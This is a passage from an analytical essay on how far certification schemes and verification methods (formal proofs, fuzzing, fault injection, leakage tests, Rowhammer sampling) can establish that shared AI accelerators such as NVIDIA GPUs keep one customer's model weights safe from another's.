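Article 15 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to make those systems accurate, robust and secure. The article lists several attacks to guard against, including poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't name hardware faults, and neither does NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

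The article's general wording is still broad enough to cover accelerators. Systems must resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their outputs or performance, which includes attackers who flip bits in a model's weights. Under the Act's introductory text, providers should also consider the underlying computing infrastructure as appropriate. A provider could reasonably respond by renting certified servers or asking its cloud company for evidence. The article doesn't require anyone to test the accelerator itself. A separate article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models' physical infrastructure, but it places no such duty on chipmakers.

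### RAND's security levels as demands from users

All of these schemes start with a product, whereas RAND, a US research organisation, started with the model weights that an AI company wants to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable thief than the one before. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. RAND concluded that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from governments to do so.

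The levels are recommendations to the companies that hold the weights, so an accelerator can't be awarded one. They matter for accelerators because a company can't protect its weights from a state if the chip that processes them leaks them. RAND recommends confidential computing to protect weights during use, among other measures, so an AI company that follows its recommendations has to ask its chip supplier for security features and evidence that they work. The SL5 Task Force, a later project, has worked on turning the highest level into concrete requirements.

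At level 5, RAND's highest, a company has to plan for an attacker who might corrupt a supplier, bribe an administrator, or open a server and tap its memory. NIAP's profile assumes that suppliers and administrators are honest, and its vulnerability analysis considers attackers of basic ability. A server could therefore meet every requirement in the profile and still give that company little of the evidence it needs.

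### Whether certificates reward paperwork

Critics of certification say that companies learn to produce documents for it, and that those documents are little evidence of how well a product resists attack. One case that supports them is from 2017, when researchers showed that a software library in widely used Infineon security chips generated encryption keys that an attacker could break. Products that used the library had passed both FIPS and Common Criteria evaluations. Evaluators missed the flaw even though they had examined those chips far more closely than NIAP's profile requires for a server, and cryptography was the chips' main purpose.

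Certification can also discourage improvements. A FIPS certificate applies to the versions the laboratory tested. If NVIDIA corrects a flaw in the H100's certified firmware, the corrected version needs further approval before a customer can call it validated. A government agency might then have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. Given the H100's 29 months, agencies could face this choice in practice, though small changes usually go through a shorter process than a first validation.

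These points are a good reason not to treat a certificate as a general mark of quality, but they are a less convincing argument against certification itself. When a laboratory checks an encryption circuit against known answers, it tests the product as well as the documents, and it will catch a circuit that encrypts incorrectly. The documents have some value too, because a security policy must state the boundary publicly, and customers can hold the vendor to it. NVIDIA's overviews of its security processors commit the company to much less.

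Certificates do the most harm when buyers read only the title. NVIDIA's H100 would satisfy a contract that asks only for "a FIPS-certified GPU", whatever the certificate's boundary encloses. If the contract instead named the property the buyer cares about, such as protection of one customer's memory from another, it would be clear that neither the FIPS certificate nor NIAP's profile covers it.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Does it reach the chip? | Main gaps for accelerators |
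|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptography inside a stated boundary | An accredited laboratory, then NIST's programme | Yes; NVIDIA's H100 has certificate #5446 at Level 2 | Rowhammer, separation of customers, hidden circuits |
| Common Criteria platform profile | A server's or laptop's hardware and firmware | A laboratory, under a national scheme | Only as part of the platform | Direct attacks between tenants, hostile administrators, the supply chain |
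| OCP S.A.F.E. | One version of a device's firmware | A reviewer that OCP has approved | Yes, its firmware | Circuits, later firmware versions |
| ISO 26262 | Dangerous malfunctions in vehicles | The companies involved, often with an outside assessor | Yes, for automotive chips | Deliberate attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | How companies manage attacks on vehicles | The companies involved, often with an outside assessor | Yes, through the supplier's work | Proof that a given chip resists attack |
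| US medical-device rules | The finished device and its software | The FDA | Indirectly | The accelerator's circuits |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products on sale in the EU | The maker, or an outside assessor for some products | Yes, if the maker sells it separately | Chips that a company only rents out |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Usually the system's provider, or an outside assessor for some systems | Indirectly | Any specific test of hardware |
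| RAND's security levels | An AI company's protection of its weights | Nobody issues certificates | Through what the company demands of suppliers | Evidence about particular chips |

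## What verifying an accelerator would require

None of these schemes requires anyone to check that one customer's memory is safe from another customer's programs on a shared GPU. A buyer who needs that assurance has to assemble the evidence. The claim that one customer's program cannot change another customer's model weights, for example, covers only integrity, and showing that the program cannot read the weights requires different evidence.

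Testing a security claim requires a threat model. For example, suppose two customers take turns on one GPU in a cloud, and one of them is an attacker. The attacker can run any CUDA program for as long as they like, but doesn't control the host and has no physical access to the machine. The cloud company and its staff are honest.

### Six smaller claims

An assurance argument breaks a claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. This claim needs at least six:

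| Part | What has to be true | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Address translation | Every address in the attacker's program leads to the attacker's own pages | A proof or thorough tests of the memory-management unit |
| Memory disturbance | Reading the attacker's rows never changes bits in the victim's | The strongest known attacks, run on a random sample of cards with the settings customers use |
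| Driver | No sequence of requests makes the driver give one customer access to the other's pages | Source-code review, fuzzing, and proofs for the code that edits page tables |
| Firmware | The control processors keep customers apart and run a version that somebody has checked | Review or proof of the code, and attestation of the version |
| Device reset | Nothing an earlier customer changed can affect the next one | A comparison of memory, settings and firmware before and after a hostile customer's turn |
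| Manufacture | The circuits match the design that the other evidence describes | Supplier records, and images of sample chips |

Address translation can fail even if every page table is correct. To save time, the memory-management unit keeps copies of recent translations. Suppose the driver takes page 70 from the attacker and gives it to the victim, who stores weights there. If the unit still holds the attacker's old translation, the attacker's next write to the old address changes the weights. The evidence therefore has to cover these copies and when the GPU discards them.

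Some of the evidence also depends on other evidence. A proof about the memory-management unit assumes that page tables keep the values the driver wrote, but Rowhammer attacks on GPUs have shown that this assumption can fail. Even if the proof is valid, it can't be relied on for protection until tests of the memory support the assumption.

*CUDA de Grâce* (2025), a talk by two IBM researchers, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's driver software that let an attacker reach other tenants, according to a summary on a conference site. The summary is weak evidence about the details, but it is a good reason to include the driver in the verification.

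Resetting an accelerator between customers involves its settings as well as its memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes settings on NVIDIA GPUs that software can change without a firmware update, including ECC and confidential computing mode. Each setting has a value for the current session and a stored value for later restarts. If a customer could change the stored value for ECC, the next customer might get a card with weaker protection. A reset test should read both values and try to change them with a customer's permissions.

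Verifying manufacture depends partly on the form in which suppliers deliver circuit blocks. According to ACM Queue, a supplier may license a block either as a hardware description (the code from which design tools generate circuits) or as a finished layout. A chip designer can run the checks below on a hardware description, but a finished layout gives the designer much less to examine.

Good evidence for each of the six claims can still leave considerable doubt about whether all of them are true. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 26% when the errors are independent, and could be as high as 30% when they aren't. The list might also be incomplete. For example, a server with several GPUs would need a further claim about the links between them.

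### Turning the threat model into properties

Pre-silicon verification checks the hardware description before a factory makes the chip, while mistakes are still cheap to correct. Engineers first turn the threat model into properties precise enough for software to check. For address translation, one property could be:

*If customer c writes to page p, then c owns p.*

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to show that a property holds for every possible input, or to find an input that breaks it, whereas testing a million writes checks only those writes.

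The ownership property covers one route to the victim's weights, an ordinary write. A designer may have overlooked others. Non-interference is a broader property that doesn't name a route. It requires that changing one customer's inputs leaves another customer's visible state unchanged. Let W(s, v, a, t) be the victim's visible state at time t, when the chip starts in state s, the victim supplies inputs v and the attacker supplies inputs a. The property is:

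*For every s, v and t, and for any two attacker inputs a and a′, W(s, v, a, t) = W(s, v, a′, t).*

What the property means depends on W. If W contains only the victim's weights, the property matches the claim. If W also includes how long the victim's program takes, a shared GPU will almost certainly violate the property, because the other customer's work can slow the program down. Swapping the two customers' roles gives a confidentiality property, under which the victim's data can't affect anything the attacker sees.

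Both properties describe the design, not the physical chip. In a normal hardware description, a memory cell keeps its value until the chip writes to it, so a solver would never find a Rowhammer flaw.

### Why the check becomes hard

To check non-interference, engineers usually give a solver two copies of the design with the same victim inputs but possibly different attacker inputs. The solver tries to prove that the victim's state is always the same in both copies.

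A circuit with 10 bits of stored state has 1,024 possible states, and two copies have about a million combinations. One megabyte of on-chip memory holds about 8.4 million bits, so it has about 2^8,400,000 possible states, and a second copy doubles the exponent. No computer could try them all, so the solver searches for an invariant, a fact that is true at the start, remains true after every step, and implies the property. For a large design, finding the right invariant can take impractically long.

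*SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make the search easier. The solver can prove a short summary of a complicated block, then use the summary in place of the block. Engineers can also suggest what should match between the two copies, such as the values of their counters, and the solver must prove these matches along with the original property.

The researchers used a language model to choose these simplifications. The solver still had to prove each one, so a bad suggestion could waste time but couldn't produce a false proof. They also gave the solver a false summary and a design with a deliberate leak to check that it rejected both. Such tests are a sensible precaution for any verification project, because a badly written property can pass on every design.

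The method sped up one proof 603 times and completed two that had previously run for 12 hours without an answer. The nine test cases included cryptographic circuits, a floating-point divider and small processors such as Ibex, but no GPU or neural-network accelerator. If a solver can fail to finish a proof for circuits of this size, a proof for a whole GPU will have to combine many smaller proofs.

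### Information-flow tracking

Information-flow tracking labels data and follows the label through the circuit. To test this claim, engineers would label everything the attacker supplies and check whether the label ever reaches the memory holding the victim's weights.

Deciding when a label should spread is difficult. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the attacker controls one input and the other is 0, the output is 0 whatever the attacker does, so a precise tracker leaves the output unlabelled. A simpler tracker labels every output that has a labelled input, which misses no flow through the gate but raises more false alarms.

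False alarms could spread quickly on a GPU. The attacker's requests affect the order in which the memory controller serves all requests, so a strict information-flow tracker may soon label most of the victim's traffic too. Engineers then have to declare some flows harmless, and each exception is an assumption that reviewers should see.

### Fuzzing the hardware description

Fuzzing runs a simulated design on many inputs and uses the results to choose the next ones. It can find flaws in designs too large for a complete proof, but it can't show that none remain.

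*You Find What You Seek* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 hardware fuzzers for circuit blocks, CPUs, on-chip networks and whole chips. It concludes that fuzzing finds only failures that the inputs can trigger and the checks can recognise. Software often crashes when something goes wrong, but a faulty circuit usually keeps running in simulation, so engineers have to define each kind of failure in advance. The review describes formal verification as the gold standard but says it doesn't scale to complex chips. It also says that industry has only begun to adopt fuzzing.

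One block in OpenTitan, an open root of trust, decides whether a request may read or write a range of addresses, much as a GPU's memory-management unit does. Its test software picks addresses at random, 98% of the time from in or near a selected range and 2% of the time from the extremes. One check looks for requests that never finish, and another looks for refused reads that return data. Neither would catch a forbidden write, but the software also compares the block's behaviour with a reference model.

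A fuzzer for the claim about weights would have to act as two customers, because one that simulated only a single customer would never find the mistake with page 70. The fuzzer would need to launch programs, reassign pages and switch between customers in many different orders, then check the victim's weights after each attempt.

### A GPU with a machine-checked proof

*Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation*, Joonhyup Lee's 2026 master's thesis at MIT, presents a small GPU called Mangrove and a proof that its design follows its instruction set, the list of operations a program can use. Software called a proof assistant confirmed each step of the proof. Lee believes this is the first such proof for a parallel design with its own scheduler.

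The main theorem guarantees that if the host loads a program and data that meet stated conditions, the results it downloads will match a stated outcome. As a demonstration, Lee verified a 22-instruction program that adds two lists of numbers. The proof guarantees that the program finishes and produces the correct sums under certain conditions, one of which is that the output doesn't overlap the inputs in memory.

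The design also runs on a reprogrammable chip. In tests there, it was about as fast as Vortex, an unverified open-source GPU, on arithmetic-heavy work, but slower on memory-heavy work because it has no data cache. Lee says adding one wouldn't require changes to the proof for the core.

Mangrove is still far from the GPU described in the claim. It has one core, and the proof treats the arithmetic, floating-point and branch circuits as components that must be verified separately. The tool that turns the design into a circuit is also unverified. The proof does not represent competing customers, and its memory model has no page tables.

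The proof also does not cover programs with a data race, in which parallel threads use the same memory location without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. This exclusion is reasonable for programmers who want correct results, but an attacker can write such a program on purpose, so a security proof would have to cover it. Security proofs exist for other processors. Lee cites MTIsolation, a hardware system that isolates software and has formal proofs of its security guarantees.

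### What NVIDIA has proved about its firmware

The best-documented use of formal methods on commercial GPUs is in firmware. NVIDIA writes some of its GPU firmware in SPARK, a programming language based on Ada. Programmers add contracts, which are conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs, and a tool tries to prove that the code always meets them.

AdaCore's *NVIDIA*, a case study by the company that sells the SPARK tools, gives most of the details. At the end of 2018, a small NVIDIA team took three months to convert nearly all of two programs from C to SPARK. One was a root of trust for code on other security processors. By mid-2022, NVIDIA had more than 50 developers trained in SPARK. They had used it for checking the GPU's firmware image, for parts of the permanent start-up code, and for components of an operating system that isolates programs on the control processors.

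For most of this code, NVIDIA aimed to prove the absence of runtime errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer or calculating a number too large to store. It also proved that some components, including root-of-trust applications, behave as their specifications require. These are very different results. Consider firmware that gives memory pages to customers:

| Version | Free of runtime errors? | Keeps customers apart? |
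|---|---|---|
| Gives the requested page to whoever asks | Yes | No |
| Gives the page only if it is free, and changes no other page's owner | Yes | Yes, if everything else obeys the ownership records |

A tool that checks only for runtime errors would accept both versions. For a tool to reject the first, a programmer has to put the ownership rule in the contract.

James Xu, an NVIDIA security manager, told AdaCore that about 70% of common published vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK, and that auditors don't need to read the code for misused pointers and similar mistakes. That leaves auditors less to check, but they would still have to read the SPARK contracts to find out whether the firmware separates customers.

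NVIDIA also uses SPARK selectively. Each of its chips contains 10 to 40 control processors, according to AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), which reports on a talk by two NVIDIA engineers. The engineers described proofs for selected modules, and in Sundaram's *Maximum Security Vision*, NVIDIA likewise refers to "certain firmware elements". Some of the selected modules call code in C or assembly language. SPARK can prove that such a call meets the other code's stated requirements, but engineers have to test what the other code returns.

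NVIDIA's design may make it easier to add proofs gradually. RISC-V International describes a separation kernel, a small program that divides the firmware into independent parts that engineers can verify separately. Because the separation depends on the kernel, a full proof would be most useful there.

The firmware proofs assumed that the processor would follow its instructions correctly, and an attack by NVIDIA's own security team made that assumption false. Moy (2021), in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link*, reports that the team examined firmware written in SPARK and found a way in through a flaw in RISC-V, the instruction set of the control processor. They exploited it by glitching the chip, which means briefly disturbing its operation to cause an error. Moy, who works for AdaCore, takes this as evidence that SPARK had closed the easier routes. That is plausible, though a failed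 search for software flaws doesn't show that there were none.

Moy adds that the proof tool doesn't detect programs that run out of memory, and doesn't check timing or resistance to cosmic rays. For the claim about weights, the SPARK work is good evidence about part of the firmware, but no evidence about the driver on the host and very little about the other parts of the argument.

### Testing the finished chip

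Post-silicon tests can reveal physical effects that the hardware description leaves out. These tests run at full speed on the real product, but testers can see much less of what happens inside it.

**Fault injection.** Testers can glitch a chip on purpose to find out whether an error at the wrong moment would make the GPU accept unsigned firmware. Islam and colleagues describe a tool that imitates faults in software by flipping bits in programs running on NVIDIA GPUs. It helps developers find out how a model behaves afterwards, but doesn't show whether an attacker could cause those flips. They also describe SoFI, which uses a description of the attacker's technique to look for dangerous faults before manufacture. It may miss faults caused by techniques nobody has described yet.

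Penetration testers can use any route the threat model allows and combine flaws that separate tests would miss, but the work can be slow and expensive. The cloud company Fly.io spent considerable time and money looking for a secure way to share NVIDIA GPUs between customers. The description of its talk, *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (2025), calls NVIDIA's existing methods for dividing a GPU "unsuitable". If testers find no flaw, a reader needs to know what they tried before drawing any conclusion.

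**Leakage tests.** These look for side channels. A leak doesn't change a weight, but it could tell an attacker when the victim is active, or reveal a key that protects commands to the GPU. Testers often compare measurements for one fixed input with measurements for random inputs, using the t-statistic:

*t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).*

Each set has an average m, a standard deviation s and a number of measurements n. The top of the fraction is the difference between the averages, and the bottom is the typical size of a difference caused by noise. By convention, testers report a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. With many measurements, noise alone produces such a value about once in 150,000 comparisons.

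Suppose an operation takes 400.6 nanoseconds on average with the fixed input and 400.0 with random ones, and both sets have a standard deviation of 10. With 10,000 measurements in each set, t is 0.6/0.141, or about 4.2, and the chip passes, but with 20,000 in each, t is 0.6/0.1, or 6, and the chip fails. A pass therefore shows only that the testers found no difference of this kind with that many measurements. A different input, a better probe or a more complex statistic might reveal a leak.

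Failing the test doesn't prove that an attacker can recover anything useful. A power recording may contain a million points, and testing each one separately would give about seven false alarms from noise alone. Testers usually repeat the measurement to see whether the same points fail.

### How much a sample of cards can show

A maker or cloud company can't run a destructive or week-long test on every card, so it has to test a sample. Suppose that it chooses 25 cards at random from a large fleet, runs a Rowhammer attack on them and finds no vulnerable card. If a fraction p of the fleet is vulnerable, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^25. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

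*(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11.*

At 95% confidence, up to about 11% of the cards could therefore still be vulnerable, or about 1,100 in a fleet of 10,000. To lower that limit to 1%, the company would have to test 299 cards and find none vulnerable.

The calculation also assumes that the test always detects a vulnerable card. If it detects only half of the vulnerable cards, the limit rises to about 23%. Rowhammer tests usually cover a small part of the memory, so they can easily miss weak cells. An RTX A6000 has about 384 banks, so a test of four banks covers about 1% of the card's memory. Testing every bank for 24 hours, one at a time, would take more than a year.

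The tested cards must also be a random sample of the fleet, because twenty-five cards from one delivery provide little evidence about cards with memory from another factory.

A stronger attack would void the result, and the company would have to test again with the new attack. An estimate based on GPUHammer, for example, would not have measured how many cards could resist GPUThor, however large the sample.

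### What outside testers would need

Someone who can only buy a card cannot get most of the evidence in the table. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* says that vendors and cloud companies are developing protections for AI hardware with limited input from the wider security community. Outsiders would need five things to check the claim.

Without documentation, testers can't always interpret what they measure. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers in confidential mode, they couldn't tell whether a zero meant that the firewall was hiding a register or that no register existed at that address. They asked NVIDIA to explain what the few readable registers do and why the host needs them.

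Formal verification, information-flow tracking and most hardware fuzzing need access to the accelerator's hardware description. A maker could let a few laboratories use it on the maker's premises, under a contract that protects trade secrets. The contract should also specify what the laboratories may publish and when, or the maker could suppress an unwelcome result.

Testers need debug cards, which let them observe the control processors, load test firmware and restore a known state after a crash. Vendors lock these functions on ordinary cards because an attacker could use them too. Debug cards may behave differently from ordinary ones, so testers should check important results on an ordinary card.

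**Published test conditions.** Gu and colleagues name the GPU model, its firmware version and the two driver versions they used, so an owner can tell whether the results apply to their machine. They also say their setup didn't support several GPUs working together. A Rowhammer report should also give the ECC setting, the temperature, and how much memory was tested and for how many hours.

**Retesting after changes.** NVIDIA usually supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor with its driver, so a routine driver update can change two parts of the argument at once. Testers would only have to repeat the tests that the update affects. Images of the chip would still be valid, because new driver code doesn't alter the circuits, but the Rowhammer tests would need repeating if new firmware changes how the GPU refreshes its memory.

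Lack of access has already limited research. Gu and colleagues describe Graviton, a 2018 proposal for confidential computing that required changes to the GPU's command processor. Because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary, Graviton's designers could evaluate it only by emulation.

### What an open root of trust leaves closed

Some of this access already exists for one part of a chip, the root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022 through the Open Compute Project. Chipmakers can build it into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips, and its hardware description and firmware are public. Anyone can read the code that measures a chip's firmware and signs the report, run a fuzzer on it, or try to prove that Caliptra's secret keys never leave the block.

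Abarajithan and colleagues note that OpenTitan provides test plans, checks and measures of test coverage for its individual blocks, in addition to its published design. An outsider can see what the developers tested and add cases they missed.

In the argument about model weights, an open root of trust such as Caliptra mainly supports the firmware claim, because it makes the report of which version is running easier to trust. Caliptra can correctly measure a chipmaker's firmware even if the code is secret, but the measurement doesn't show whether the firmware keeps customers separate. The memory-management unit, the driver and the memory chips are outside Caliptra.

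The design around the block is also closed. The chipmaker decides how to connect the block to the rest of the chip, and supplies parts such as the fuses that hold its secrets and the source of its random numbers. A mistake in those connections could expose a key even if the public design is perfect. Buyers can't tell from the published code whether the factory built the circuit it describes.

### Cost, trade secrets and help for attackers

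Proofs can take less time than engineers expect if they choose the code carefully. Xu had guessed that writing firmware in SPARK would take twice as long as in C, but after his team used SPARK for small, isolated components, he called the actual delay "a minor annoyance". He said this in a case study for the company that sells SPARK, and his team's experience wouldn't carry over to a proof about a whole GPU. The separation kernel and the code that edits page tables are probably the best places to start, because they are small and many other protections depend on them.

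Trade secrets are a reasonable objection to publishing a complete design, since a competitor could copy years of work, but a weaker objection to publishing the property being verified, its assumptions and the results. Joonhyup Lee points out that someone who wants to trust a machine-checked proof needs to audit the theorem, not every step. A laboratory with access to a closed GPU's design could run the check and publish the exact theorem. Readers would still have to trust the laboratory and the maker's claim that the factory used the same design.

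Openness can also help attackers. A description of an undocumented register may save them weeks of work, and a flaw in the circuits may persist for years because no update can remove it. But secrecy didn't prevent outside researchers from mapping the A6000's memory or examining the H100's message queues. Secrecy probably delays less skilled attackers most, but it also delays honest testers.

A maker can reduce the risk by controlling the order of publication. It could fix firmware flaws before releasing the details. For flaws it can't fix, it could immediately tell customers which cards and settings are affected, and withhold the attack code until they have had time to move sensitive work. Customers need that warning even if it gives attackers a hint, because otherwise they will keep sharing cards that the maker knows are unsafe.
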